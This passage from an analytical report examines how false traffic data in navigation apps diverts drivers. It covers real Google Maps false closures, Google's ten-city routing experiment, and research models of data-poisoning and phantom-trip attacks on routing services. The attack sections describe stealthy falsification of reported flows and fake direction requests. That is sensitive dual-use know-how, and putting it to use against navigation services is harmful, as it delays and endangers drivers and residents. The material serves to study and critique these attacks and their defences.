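Nine months later, on a Tuesday, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 motorway as closed between Niedernhausen and the Wiesbaden interchange for more than half a day. The main account is a City of Wiesbaden press release, *False Report Circulated for Hours*. According to the city, many drivers left the motorway and tried to follow supposed detours, which hit inner-city traffic especially hard during rush hour.

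Andreas Kowol, the head of the city's transport department, complained most about the slow correction, which he said should take minutes instead of hours. The press release gives no cause and includes no reply from Google.

### The A9 in Perthshire, September 2026

The A9 is the main road north from Perth. When Google Maps wrongly showed it as closed, the app recommended a single-lane road near the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig. Drawing on a BBC report, deCourville (2026) writes in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* that two-way traffic quickly overwhelmed this road. Several drivers had to reverse to get out, while others sped past people's homes. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that the diversion paralysed three villages for an entire weekend and that some residents could not leave home.

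Google said it had fixed the problem, but users reported traffic trouble days later. deCourville calls the problem a software glitch but cites no explanation from Google. The published accounts do not show whether the false closure outlasted the announced fix or came back.

### Evidence that traffic moved

Reports of all three incidents describe the whole sequence: a false closure, a recommended detour, drivers who took it, and jams along the way. The experiments on Waze and the Berlin handcart showed only the first part of this sequence. None of the reports includes vehicle counts or a comparison with a normal day, so the number of diverted drivers is unknown.

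The missing comparison matters most in Germany, where DPA notes that holiday traffic already threatened to clog the roads. Some of the jams on secondary roads might have formed anyway. Still, heavy holiday traffic would normally slow the motorways too, and other services showed them moving freely. Thubron infers, without traffic counts, that the motorways were probably quieter than usual.

Wiesbaden is a better test in this respect because the error happened on an ordinary working day and affected a single stretch of road. Traffic counts from the A3 and the city's main streets on the Tuesdays before and after would show roughly how much traffic shifted. The city published no counts, and it had a reason to stress the damage because it was pressing Google for faster corrections.

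In the A9 case, the setting partly makes up for the missing numbers. A single-lane country road has little through traffic on most days, so drivers reversing out of a jam are a strong sign that something unusual brought them there. The available accounts are second-hand, and deCourville dates the German incident to June 2025 instead of May, so the finer details may be unreliable.

Journalists are also more likely to report false closures that cause trouble than ones that nearly every driver ignores. The three incidents therefore show that false road data can divert real traffic, but not how often it does so or how large the typical effect is.

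### Whether total delay rose or only moved

Jams on the detours do not by themselves prove that drivers as a whole lost time. Traffic may have moved faster on the roads that some drivers left, saving time for those who stayed. The difference between a false closure and a false delay helps in judging the net effect.

In the two-road example, drivers stopped leaving road A once its real time advantage cancelled the false delay. A false closure has no such balance point if the routing program excludes the road, because the program will not send anyone back, however empty A becomes or however badly B jams. Only drivers who distrust the app, check another service or see traffic moving on the "closed" road will return. The closest case in the earlier example is the frozen display, which eventually emptied road A.

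The earlier example with a wide road A and an easily congested road B is nearer to what happened in Perthshire. Suppose that 500 drivers leave A because they believe it is closed:

| | Before | During the false closure |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on A | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Time on A (minutes) | 30 | 29.5 |
| Vehicles on B | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Time on B (minutes) | 30 | 70.6 |
| Total (vehicle-minutes) | 90,000 | about 150,200 |

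The 1,500 drivers who remain on A save half a minute each, or 750 vehicle-minutes altogether. The 1,500 drivers on B, two thirds of whom were already there, lose about 60,900 vehicle-minutes. Almost all of this delay is new rather than moved from A, because A was already flowing well and could not become much faster when some of its traffic left.

Other drivers can offset some of the shift by leaving the detour, but not much of it on a village road. In the first two-road example, informed drivers could make room for at most 1,000 app users on B, because B's normal traffic was 1,000 drivers. When a detour normally carries hardly any through traffic, few drivers can leave it, so even a small share of app users who follow the directions adds to the load.

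Total delay therefore almost certainly rose in Perthshire. It probably also rose in Wiesbaden, where the diverted drivers joined rush-hour city traffic. The effect in Germany in 2025 is harder to judge. If holiday traffic had already brought some motorways close to a standstill, diverting part of it could have saved the remaining drivers a lot of time, just as a small false delay on A reduced the total in the first example. The reports of gridlock on secondary roads make a net increase in delay more likely, but its size is unknown.

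### Why the errors lasted for hours or days

One hypothesis is that a false closure reduces the data that would correct it. The app directs users away from the road, so fewer phones report normal speeds there. The operator then has less evidence that the road is open, and the closure stays on the map. If the loop gain k were close to 1, the error would last long after its original cause had gone. Predictive policing may have a similar problem, since its predictions can determine where police collect data.

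This is conjecture, because none of the reports on these incidents contains the idea or a test of it. It has indirect support from Storch and colleagues' lock-in cycle and from the false jams on Waze, which lasted far longer if no real driver passed. A closure may work differently, because an operator can store it as a separate record that speed readings do not automatically override.

A simple shortage of phones is an implausible explanation for false closures on motorways. Suppose that half the vehicles on a road normally carry a reporting phone, that nine in ten drivers obey a false closure, and that the operator needs five phones moving at normal speed to reopen the road. A motorway with 2,000 vehicles an hour would still supply 100 reporting phones an hour, enough to reopen it in three minutes. A lane with ten vehicles an hour would need about ten hours. These numbers are invented, but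 the contrast does not depend much on the exact values. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for quiet roads, but all three incidents began on busy ones.

McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, explains that when a user reports a crash or roadworks, the app asks other users to confirm it, and the report normally expires if nobody does. A false report should therefore disappear sooner when fewer drivers pass. McNeal also describes a glitch in October 2026 that kept old reports on the map for hours or even days, apparently in particular areas such as Chicago. Errors can thus last a long time when the expiry process fails, even if no phone data is lost. Nothing links that glitch to the A9, and the expiry rule may not cover closures reported by sources other than users.

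In an earlier error, Google Maps showed the A9 as closed during roadworks near Perth and diverted traffic through villages such as Almondbank, The Courier reported. One man in Almondbank said the problem had lasted at least a month. After residents and the council complained, the app showed the road as open, but it showed it as closed again within a couple of days, according to Claire McLaren, a local councillor. Google did not confirm a cause.

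If a lack of phone data had kept that closure on the map, the correction should have lasted, because app users would have returned to the reopened road and supplied new data. The closure came back, which suggests that some source kept supplying it or that the operator's software kept restoring it from an old record. This is also an inference, but it fits the sequence of events better.

Several other cases suggest problems with how Google Maps handles roadworks and corrections. In Iceland, the app kept directing travellers away from the road to Keflavík Airport after the road authority had sent Google the correct information. The road was open, with reduced speed limits because of construction, according to Iceland Monitor's *Google Maps error says Reykjanesbraut is closed* (2025). In Italy, Google Maps told drivers to leave the Brenner motorway when roadworks had only narrowed the carriageway,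 the news agency 9colonne reported. In British Columbia, road officials told Google "to no avail" that a major highway was open, according to CTV News' *Google Maps incorrectly suggests weeks-long closure on major B.C. highway*.

Software that misread a partial closure as a full one would explain the Icelandic and Italian errors. A related mistake is possible for the A9 in 2026, because side roads next to it really were closed. Transport Scotland lists works from 16 February that closed part of General Wade's Military Road at Kindallachan, near Guay. Its *A9 Dualling* notice announces the closure of Rotmell Road, which joins the A9 further south, from 22 June for up to 12 months. Software that assigned either closure to the A9 would produce the error that drivers saw, but no source makes this connection.

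The simplest explanation that fits most of these cases is that Google was slow to correct its errors. In early May 2025, Google Maps showed motorway tunnels in the German state of Thuringia as closed, and DPA reports that the service corrected its directions after the police complained. The alternative explanation is that false closures suppress their own correction, which Google could test with data it already holds. If this is true, the number of phones on the affected road should fall sharply after the closure appears, and errors should last longer on roads where fewer phones remain.

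## Google's experiment with altered routes in ten US cities

Reports on the false closures described diverted traffic but did not compare it with traffic on a normal day. Google made such a comparison in an experiment with a much gentler change in routing. Over six months, it raised the perceived cost of about 100 congested road segments in each of ten large US cities on some days and left it unchanged on others. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, published in *Nature Cities* in 2026, reports the results, and Arora and Kreidieh summarise them for Google. The experiment is the best field measurement so far of how perceived cost affects traffic across a network. An attacker who faked jams on the same segments would also raise their perceived cost, though with a different aim.

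### How Google changed the routes

Google picked congested cities with suitable data for checking the results. In each city, it chose road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. When a trip would normally have used one of these segments, the modified routing program favoured an alternative that took about as long and used similar kinds of road. The program changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

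The experiment changed how the program compared routes, so the traffic-state estimate could stay accurate. Live data could therefore still draw drivers back to a targeted segment that had become faster. The measured effects include any such damping within the day, but its strength, and therefore the loop gain, cannot be determined from them.

A false jam would differ by also turning the road red on the map, which may put off drivers who look at the map without asking for directions. Arora and Kreidieh mention no such change to the display. They also don't state how large the added penalty was, so their figures can't be converted into an effect per minute of false delay.

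### Why whole days and whole cities

An experiment that reroutes some trips at random and compares them with the rest can give the wrong answer, because both groups share the same roads. Every car that leaves a crowded highway makes it faster for the cars that stay.

The two-road example shows how badly the comparison can mislead. Suppose that Google assigns half of road A's 2,000 drivers to a treatment group and sends 100 of them to B. Road A now takes 29 minutes instead of 30, and B takes 31. Total travel time falls from 90,000 to 89,200 vehicle-minutes, a saving of 16 seconds per driver across both roads. But the treatment group averages 29.2 minutes and the control group 29, which would suggest that rerouting added 12 seconds to the average trip. The treatment looks worse by comparison because the control group has received much of the benefit.

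Treating only some districts would have a similar problem, since people drive between districts. Moro (2026), in *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, examined three transport measures in Boston and New York. Comparisons based on geographic distance showed no effect or a negative one. When exposure to each measure was defined by where people travelled, the same data showed substantial effects, including a rise of about 16% in overall activity from Boston's free-fare programme.

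Google avoided both problems by applying the altered routing to a whole city and alternating it daily with normal routing, which is called a switchback or crossover design. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday switches between altered and normal routing from one week to the next. Over 26 weeks, there are 13 Mondays with altered routing and 13 with normal routing. Bad weather and football matches fall on both kinds of day, so their effects roughly cancel out.

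A weakness of this method is that one day can affect the next. A commuter who discovers a good route on a Tuesday with altered routing may take it again on a normal Wednesday. This makes the two kinds of day more alike, so the comparison understates the effect. Short treatments also cannot show how drivers would adapt to months of uninterrupted altered routing.

### Separating the effect from ordinary variation

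Traffic varies from day to day for many reasons, and the effects here are small. Suppose, for illustration, that a city's average speed normally varies by 5% between days. With 90 days of each kind, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. A gain of 2% would be detectable in a single city, but a gain of 0.35% would not. Combining ten cities would reduce the standard error to about 0.24 points, still large compared with 0.35%.

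To get more out of the data, Google used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates effects for cities and for hours of the day together and lets each estimate borrow information from the others. A simple version works as follows:

city estimate = w × (result from that city's data) + (1 − w) × (average of all cities)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the city's own result, and τ measures how much the true effects differ between cities. Suppose a city's own data show a 5% gain, the average is 2% and τ is 1 point. If s = 2, the city's result gets a weight of 0.2 and the estimate falls to 2.6%. If s = 0.5, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 4.4%. The model thus treats an extreme result from noisy data mostly as luck. However, the estimates for different cities are no longer independent, so ten similar figures would be weaker evidence than ten separate experiments.

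### Speeds and travel times

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of around 2%, averaged across cities, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. On the much larger set of affected segments, which includes the roads that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. Arora and Kreidieh describe these wider results as more diffuse but still positive. They call the improvements statistically significant and chart the probability distribution of each outcome, but they give no numerical intervals in their summary. The 2% figure is more reliable than the 0.35% figure, which depends more on how well the model removes ordinary variation.

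The gain also differed between cities. Interia's *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach*, a Polish news report, gives increases on the targeted segments of about 4.6% in Los Angeles and 3.3% in Atlanta. Since the average was near 2%, some of the other cities must have gained less than that.

Press accounts report the same 0.7% fall in travel time but differ on which drivers it applies to. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, applies it to cars in the highly congested areas, while Interia applies it to the average duration of whole trips. Roepel's reading fits the speed increases better. A driver who spends a third of a trip on targeted segments would save about 0.7% if those segments became 2% faster. A 0.35% rise in speed on all affected roads would shorten trips by only about 0.35%, although averages over roads and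 averages over trips need not match exactly. On a half-hour trip, 0.7% is about 13 seconds.

Small diversions can help both the road that loses cars and the network as a whole because congestion is uneven. Under the BPR function with a = 0.15 and an exponent of 4, a road carrying one and a half times its capacity becomes about 1.7% quicker when it loses 1% of its traffic, while a road at half its capacity becomes only 0.04% slower when it gains 1%. In Atlanta, the altered routing moved cars from the central highway to many segments, mostly around the edge of the region, each of which gained a little traffic. In San Francisco, according to Interia, Google sent some drivers from US 101 to Interstate 280. Those who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, and those who moved barely noticed a difference.

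Evidence from New York's congestion charge supports this explanation. Since January 2025, entering the central business district in a passenger vehicle has cost $9 at most hours. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large US cities. They found that speeds rose by 11% inside the charging zone and also increased outside it, especially on roads that drivers often use to reach the zone. They attribute the size of the gains to steep congestion curves, on which a small drop in traffic raises speed a lot. The two studies share researchers and a data source, so they are not fully independent. The charge could also lead people not to drive at all, whereas the routing experiment could only move cars already on the road.

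Çolak, Lima and González had simulated central routing in five cities in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* and found that moderate attention to the common good was enough for significant collective savings. The 6.5% that Arora and colleagues found in Salt Lake City comes from comparing drivers' previous routes with the fastest routes according to live data, while the field experiment compares two versions of Google's own routing. The Salt Lake City model's trip times also typically differed from observed ones by 17% outside the peak and 25% during it. Errors like these partly cancel when researchers compare two simulated scenarios, but they make it hard to trust a simulated effect of well under 1%. A field test can detect an effect that small if it runs for long enough.

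### Consent and new traffic

Some commentators objected to how Google had used its customers. Smith (2026) did so in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, published on the conservative site RedState. *Googlova navigacija vas nalašč pelje po počasnejši poti*, an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, objected that Google alone, "like some god of silicon", had chosen whom to sacrifice.

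Roepel points out that users could still select another route. This answers only part of the objection, because drivers who do not know that the program has another goal have little reason to check. The restriction to routes of similar length is a better defence, since it kept what drivers gave up small. But it does not address the effect on people who never used the app. In the two-road example, B's 1,000 regular drivers are offered no choice, and each loses a minute when 100 cars arrive from A. Arora and Kreidieh write that the gains benefit all road users. Their figures support this on average, but some roads could have become slower despite the average gain of 0.35%.

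A faster highway can also attract new traffic, which economists call induced demand. People who used to take the train or avoid the rush hour may start driving on it, and the gain shrinks. Roepel mentions public transport among the factors that the study left open. Induced demand is unlikely to have distorted the results, because a saving of 13 seconds would hardly persuade anyone to give up the train. It could matter if Google made the change permanent and much larger, but a test that switches every day would not detect it.

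If a false jam stayed on the map for months, some people would leave earlier, travel by train or stay at home. The trips people gave up would be part of the damage, but speed measurements would not capture them.

### From a helpful change to a harmful one

The experiment shows that altering under 2% of trips can measurably change speeds across a city. Google chose both the roads and the alternative routes in order to help, so the experiment does not measure how much harm an attacker could do by altering routes.

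The closest harmful counterpart would be to make the same bottlenecks look slightly quicker than they are, so that a few more drivers use them. For small errors, the harm should be about as large as the benefit. In the two-road example, a small false delay on the overused road A lowers total travel time. The table gives the change in that total, in vehicle-minutes, and shows how large the error can get before the harm and the benefit are no longer about equal.

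| Error in A's perceived time (minutes) | If A looks slower than it is | If A looks faster than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −450 | +550 |
| 5 | −1,250 | +3,750 |
| 10 | 0 | +10,000 |
| 20 | +10,000 | +30,000 |

At one minute, a helpful error saves about as much time as a harmful one wastes. For larger errors the gap grows quickly, because a helpful error can save at most the 1,250 vehicle-minutes that selfish routing wastes, while a harmful one can add far more than that. If an attacker made Google's segments look slightly more attractive, by as much as Google made them look less attractive, a reasonable first guess is that traffic on them would slow by around 2%. The experiment gives no basis for guessing the effect of a large error.

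Steep congestion curves add to the imbalance. On a road at capacity with the same BPR curve, travel time is 1.15 times that of an empty road. Removing a fifth of the traffic cuts this to 1.06, while adding a fifth raises it to 1.31, so the extra cars slow the road by nearly twice as much as the missing cars speed it up. An attacker who faked a jam on a free-flowing highway could push cars towards the bottlenecks that Google was trying to relieve.

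Google's limit on detours mattered at least as much. In a made-up example, 1,000 drivers an hour use a road, and their next-best routes are 0 to 30 minutes longer, spread evenly across that range. If the routing program accepts only alternatives that are up to one minute longer, about 33 drivers switch and together lose 17 minutes. If there is no such limit and the program is given a false delay of 20 minutes, 667 drivers switch and lose about 6,700 minutes. That is 20 times as many drivers and 400 times as much lost time, not counting any delays they cause other drivers. The loss grows with the square of the longest detour the program accepts whenever the alternatives are spread evenly like this.

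Google also kept its altered routes to similar types of road, whereas a false jam can divert drivers onto unsuitable ones. Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, who collaborated on the ten-city experiment, had earlier warned that apps were guiding cars off the freeway onto city streets that cannot cope with them (Sanders, 2018, *Why traffic apps make congestion worse*). Some residents had put up fake detour signs or tried to trick the apps into sending cars elsewhere, a home-made form of data poisoning. In simulations by Bayen's team, described by City Monitor, drivers who took shortcuts on unsuitable roads clogged the minor roads while the main roads stayed congested. One plausible reason is that a queue on a small street can reach back up the exit ramp and block the freeway. The BPR function cannot represent this, because it treats the delay on each road separately.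 The village road beside the A9 was a similarly unsuitable alternative.

An outsider would struggle to copy the experiment by faking phones. Google targeted busy segments, where there are many real phones, and in the Santa Barbara tests, Waze gave extra weight to the majority of reports. False closures may be easier to introduce on such roads, as the German motorways suggest, but they would divert far more than 2% of trips if most drivers obeyed them. Estimates for diversions that large come from simulations.

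A small, lasting manipulation would be hard to notice. Google could measure a 2% change because it knew which days it had altered, but an operator looking for an attack would not know which days to compare. Wang and colleagues propose checking phone data against road sensors, which could reveal false speeds without that knowledge. The check would miss an intruder who altered the routing costs directly, as Google did in its experiment, because the speed readings would still be correct.

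## A poisoned equilibrium computed for the Sioux Falls road network

Google's experiment changed the recommended route for under 2% of trips. Researchers have had to compute what false data could do across a whole network. Pan and Zhu did so for a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, a standard test case in transport research with 24 junctions and 76 one-way road links. In their model, an attacker poisons the live inputs of a navigation service, and every driver believes the result. At the peak of the attack, total travel time was more than four times the lowest possible total. That figure depends on several assumptions, one of which allows the model to count traffic that could not exist.

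The attacker first chooses how to falsify the data, and the drivers then respond, an arrangement game theorists call a Stackelberg game. As in Wang and colleagues' attacks on traffic estimators, the attacker's optimisation problem contains a second one, but here the inner problem describes how drivers choose routes rather than how an estimate is fitted.

### How false flows enter the equilibrium

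Without an attack, the user equilibrium is the solution of Beckmann's minimisation problem:

minimise Σ ∫₀^{q_e} t_e(z) dz over all flows q that carry the demand Q

Here q_e is the flow on road e, t_e is that road's delay curve, and Q lists how many people travel between each origin and destination. If a few drivers switch routes, the sum changes by their number times the new route's travel time minus the old route's, so it falls if the new route is faster. At the minimum, no switch can lower the sum, so no driver can save time by switching.

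The attacker falsifies both the reported traffic on each road and the reported demand for trips. The attacker uses a table of fractions, M, to move reported traffic between roads, for instance by reporting 10% of the cars on one road as if they were on another. A second table, D, is used to move reported trips from one origin-destination pair to another. The fractions for each road must add up to one, so the total reported traffic stays the same and checking it doesn't reveal the attack.

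Drivers respond to the travel times that belong to the reported flows, Mq. They settle into what Pan and Zhu call a poisoned Wardrop equilibrium, which solves

minimise Σ ∫₀^{(Mq)_e} t_e(z) dz over q, where Mq carries the reported demand DQ

The real flows q enter this problem only through Mq. If we write x for Mq, we get Beckmann's original problem with x in place of q and DQ in place of Q. The reported flows are therefore an ordinary equilibrium for the reported demand. If the attacker leaves demand alone, the operator's map looks the same as it would on a day without an attack. In the two-road example, reporting half of road B's traffic as being on A has the same effect as a false delay of 20 minutes. The operator sees the usual 1,000 vehicles on B when there are 2,000.

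### Disruption against stealth

The attacker chooses M and D to minimise

½(‖M − I‖² + ‖D − I‖²) − γR

The table I stands for honest reporting, with every car on its own road, and each squared term adds up the squares of all departures from it. R is the poisoned price of anarchy:

R = total travel time at the poisoned equilibrium / total travel time at the honest system optimum

Both totals use true travel times. The weight γ sets how much the attacker values disruption compared with staying close to the truth.

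Reporting all of one road's traffic as if it were on another changes two entries by 1, which gives the attacker a penalty of 1. Moving 10% of the traffic on each of ten roads gives a penalty of only 0.1, because the changes are squared. Pan and Zhu say they scale γ with the square root of the number of links. If γ is exactly √76, or about 8.7, the attacker will misreport the entire traffic of eight roads to raise R by 1, which is not very stealthy. The penalty also only approximates the risk of detection. It is the same for a country lane and a motorway, and it leaves out any sensors the operator could use to check the flows.

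Even an attacker who cares a great deal about stealth nearly always gains from some small falsification. For a small falsification of size s, the penalty grows with s², but the harm grows in proportion to s if the attacker makes overused roads look emptier than they are.

### What the sensitivity result says and needs

Pan and Zhu prove that a small change in the falsification causes a limited change in traffic. Near any given attack, the real flows change by at most a constant times the change in M and D, so they cannot jump. The same holds for total travel time, with a constant that grows with the size of the network, the total demand, and the height and steepness of the delay curves. This is the Lipschitz property that Wang and colleagues recommended checking in traffic estimators, applied here to the traffic itself.

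Researchers had asked a similar question about real changes in demand. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) notes that demand grows with population and car ownership, and that several studies have examined how smoothly the equilibrium responds to such growth.

An attacker using a gradient also needs the flows to respond smoothly. This requires every road's travel time to rise smoothly with its flow, and every unused route to be slower than the routes in use. If only 1,000 vehicles an hour travelled in the two-road example, road B would be empty but just as quick as A. Some drivers would then switch to B if A looked slightly slower, but nobody would move if A looked slightly faster.

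The proof also requires M to be invertible, so that the reported flows determine the real ones. Pan and Zhu assume this, but an attacker can make M non-invertible by reporting the combined traffic of two roads as an even split between them. A guarantee about small changes is also of little use for large ones, because its constant may be large.

### A month of evacuation under attack

In the case study, 34,200 people a day leave four emergency locations for ten shelters, and the evacuation lasts a month. The attacker wants to slow it down but cannot see how each road responds. After each attempt, the attacker learns only the total travel time once traffic has settled. The attacker therefore searches by trial and error, making small random changes to M and D and moving towards those that gave the best mix of damage and stealth.

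After 15 days R was above 4, and from day 20 it stayed at about 3.6. Four links carried traffic far above their capacity and had severe delays. Pan and Zhu interpret the levelling-off as a sign that the attacker had found a local optimum, an attack that no small change would improve.

The fall from 4 to 3.6 does not mean that drivers were adapting, because the attacker was never maximising R alone and the search is noisy. The proof that the method works requires the number of trials to grow polynomially with the number of entries in M, which is 76 × 76 = 5,776, but the study scaled it only with √76. The attacker's steps also shrink by a factor of 0.95 as the search proceeds, so the curve would eventually flatten even if the attacker had not found an optimum.

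The set-up also assumes that evacuation traffic reaches a new equilibrium in each trial, even though the attacker can run several trials a day. Commuters may approach an equilibrium over weeks of driving the same route, but people usually flee a disaster only once. In an evacuation, the navigation service would have to calculate the equilibrium itself, and everyone would have to follow the resulting routes.

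### Limits on the price of anarchy

Pan and Zhu note that attacks can cause worse inefficiency than the established limits allow, and they cite the limit of 4/3 for straight-line delay curves. Delays in this network follow the BPR function, which is a fourth-power curve, so the right limit for comparison is about 2.15.

A variant of Pigou's example reaches this limit. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes x⁴ hours when a share x of the drivers use it. At equilibrium everybody takes the second road and travels for 60 minutes. In the system optimum about 67% take it and travel for 12 minutes, while the others travel for 60, so the average is 27.9 minutes. The equilibrium average is 2.15 times as long.

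A short argument shows why no network with such curves can do worse. Let q be the equilibrium flows and q* the optimal ones. At equilibrium, drivers already use the quickest routes at current travel times, so moving them to the optimal routes would not save any time if those travel times stayed fixed:

Σ q t(q) ≤ Σ q* t(q)

The right-hand side is larger than the optimal total because it uses the equilibrium's travel times. For fourth-power curves, the excess is at most 0.535 times the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus 0.535 times itself, which makes it at most 1/(1 − 0.535), or about 2.15, times the optimal total. For straight lines, the fraction is a quarter and the bound is 4/3. Benita and colleagues derive a formula for drivers who reject long detours, and it gives the same two bounds if the permitted detour grows without limit.

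False data break the first step, because drivers then choose the routes that only look quickest. Suppose that each road has a fixed false delay d. The same argument now gives

equilibrium total ≤ (optimal total + Σ d(q* − q)) / (1 − 0.535)

The added term multiplies each road's false delay by how many fewer drivers use that road than at the optimum. The limit therefore loosens as the false delays grow, so a ratio of 3.6 does not contradict any theorem. By contrast, *Informational Braess' Paradox* shows that the worst-case inefficiency stays the same when drivers' knowledge is merely incomplete, with different drivers knowing of different sets of roads.

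R also uses the system optimum as its baseline, so it includes any time that selfish routing wastes without an attack. In theory, travel time at the honest equilibrium can be at most 2.15 times the optimum. At that limit, an R of 3.6 would mean that the attack multiplied travel time by about 1.7. If the honest equilibrium were close to the optimum, the attack would account for nearly the whole factor of 3.6. The baseline may therefore exaggerate the attack's effect, but it cannot explain all of it. This reasoning assumes that the flows behind R are possible.

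### Traffic that serves no real demand

The poisoned problem only requires the reported flows to carry the reported demand, and in general the real flows don't carry the real demand.

Suppose that 3,000 vehicles an hour take road 1 to a junction and continue on either road 2 or road 3. The attacker reports 10% of road 1's traffic as if it were on road 2 and leaves demand unchanged. The reported flow on road 1 must be 3,000, which is 90% of the real flow, so the real flow has to be 3,333. The reported flows on roads 2 and 3 must also add up to 3,000, but 333 of those vehicles are really on road 1, so the real flows on roads 2 and 3 add up to 2,667. In this solution, 3,333 vehicles an hour reach the junction and 2,667 leave it, although only 3,000 are travelling. A larger falsification can even make a real flow negative.

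Such errors can have a large effect on R because congestion rises steeply with traffic. Under a BPR function with an exponent of 4, 11% more traffic on road 1 increases the total time lost to congestion there by 69%, although no driver has changed route. Roads 2 and 3 lose traffic in this example, which offsets some or all of the increase. But an attacker searching for a high R will favour falsifications that put the surplus vehicles where they cause the most delay.

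Pan and Zhu also define the poisoned equilibrium in words, and this definition differs from the problem they analyse. Under it, the real flows obey conservation, so vehicles no longer vanish at junctions. But the flows carry the reported demand, so people travel to the wrong places. If the attacker reports trips to a nearby shelter as trips to a distant one, people in the model travel to the distant one. Real evacuees would not change their destination because a server had misrecorded it, unless the service also assigned the shelters.

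A sound calculation would require q to carry Q and let drivers compare routes by the travel times at Mq. The equilibrium would generally not minimise a Beckmann sum, because the perceived time on one road would depend on traffic on others, but other standard methods could find it. Pan and Zhu do not report such a calculation, so it is unknown how much of the 3.6 comes from impossible or misdirected traffic, and the number should not be taken as an estimate of what an attack on Sioux Falls would do.

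### Overloaded roads and obedient drivers

The BPR function ignores queues that block other roads, and it also lets a road carry any amount of traffic, only more slowly. On a real road, vehicles beyond the capacity have to wait. The formula can therefore give too much delay or too little. If traffic arrives at three times a road's capacity for an hour, the average driver waits an hour in the queue, however long the road is. With a = 0.15 and an exponent of 4, the BPR function instead multiplies the empty-road time by about 13, which adds 24 minutes on a two-minute road and two hours on a ten-minute road. The worst delays in the evacuation study occur on links far above capacity, where the formula describes real roads least well, and the total depends heavily on those links.

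Every driver in the study also follows the falsified data, and nobody notices a jam or remembers a better route. In the two-road example, a false delay did no harm as long as few drivers used the app and the others knew the true times. Ka and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, simulated day-by-day attacks on the Sioux Falls network with partly compliant drivers. When trust stayed fixed, total travel time rose by 6% to 65% compared with an unattacked baseline.

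The attack must also continue for the poisoned equilibrium to last. In a follow-up paper, *On the Resilience of Traffic Networks under Non-Equilibrium Learning*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2022) falsified the flow data on the Sioux Falls network once and then let the service learn from true delays. Traffic returned close to equilibrium within 15 time steps. The poisoned equilibrium therefore describes traffic under permanent, undetected falsification.

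### Phantom trips

An attacker who wants more cars on a particular road, perhaps to bring customers past a shop, may not care about total travel time. *Strategic Information Attacks on Incentive-Compatible Navigational Recommendations in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2023) studies an attacker of this kind, who creates fake users that request directions but never drive. The navigation service plans for real and fake trips together, so it predicts congestion on the usual routes and sends some real users along the target road instead. The attacker looks for the smallest number of fake trips that will bring a chosen number of real users onto that road.

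In a test with 20 real users on a five-junction network, 30 well-chosen phantom trips brought the expected real traffic on the target road to the desired level of 10. The same number of phantom trips, spread evenly or at random, increased traffic there but missed that level.

In *PRADA* (proactive risk assessment of demand attacks), Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024) applied the attack to the Sioux Falls layout. Forty real users travelled between two pairs of junctions, and fewer than 35 phantom trips raised the real flow on the target road from 12 to 20. The attack did not affect two links that all users travelling between one of the pairs had to take, because phantom trips can only divert users who have another route.

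Flow on the target road rose by two thirds, from 12 users to 20, but under the delay formula in *PRADA* this makes the road only about 4% slower. Every road in the test had a capacity of 50, more than the number of real users. The framework's index of network-wide impact averages the percentage change in flow over all roads, counting increases and decreases alike, so it would give a high score to an attack that moved many drivers without delaying them.

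Both tests also needed many phantom trips, about one and a half per real user in the first and almost one per real user in the second. The tests model a service that plans from requested trips and a known delay formula. A service that relied mainly on measured speeds would detect less traffic than expected, because phantom users do not drive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but the service in their model does not learn from it.

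As a defence, they limit how far a recommendation may depart from the one the same user received before. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities of each route:

Σ p log(p / p_old) ≤ T

The limit T reflects how much the user trusts the service. If a user previously had an even chance of being sent along either of two routes, a limit of 0.1 lets the service change the odds to about 72 to 28. This limit reduced the attack's impact more than the alternative defence, which gave each user the new recommendation with a probability of one half and cut the impact by about half. But the service cannot distinguish a phantom surge from a real one, so a low limit also delays its response to real changes in traffic.

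### When false data shorten the average trip

Yang and colleagues also constructed an example of what they call the resilience paradox, in which a local attack lowers total travel time. Their example uses the road layout of Braess's paradox, a classic example in which an extra road makes everyone slower. Thirty drivers go from A to B through either C or D, and a shortcut from C to D takes almost no time. The published totals fit travel times of flow/10 on roads A–C and D–B, and 2 on roads C–B and A–D.

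At equilibrium, ten drivers take each of the three routes, every trip takes 4 units, and total travel time is 120. The attacker wants more users on D–B and invents enough trips on the shortcut from C to D to make it look congested. The service then splits the drivers evenly between the two outer routes, which cuts each trip to 3.5 units and the total to 105. A false delay on the shortcut has the same effect.

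If the attacker instead makes the same fixed-time roads look slower, the attack is harmful, as the last two rows of the table show.

| False data | Drivers on the shortcut | Total travel time | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 120 | 1.14 |
| Shortcut looks slower by 0.5 or more | 0 | 105 | 1.00 |
| C–B and A–D each look slower by 0.5 | 20 | 145 | 1.38 |
| C–B and A–D each look slower by 1 | 30 | 180 | 1.71 |

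At the honest equilibrium, A–C and D–B carry 20 cars each, and one more car on either road delays the other drivers by about 2 units in total. A driver on the shortcut uses both roads and so delays the others by about 4 units, while a driver on an outer route delays them by about 2. All three routes take equally long, so a driver who leaves the shortcut loses no time and saves the others about 2 units. A false estimate that pushes drivers towards the shortcut therefore increases total delay.

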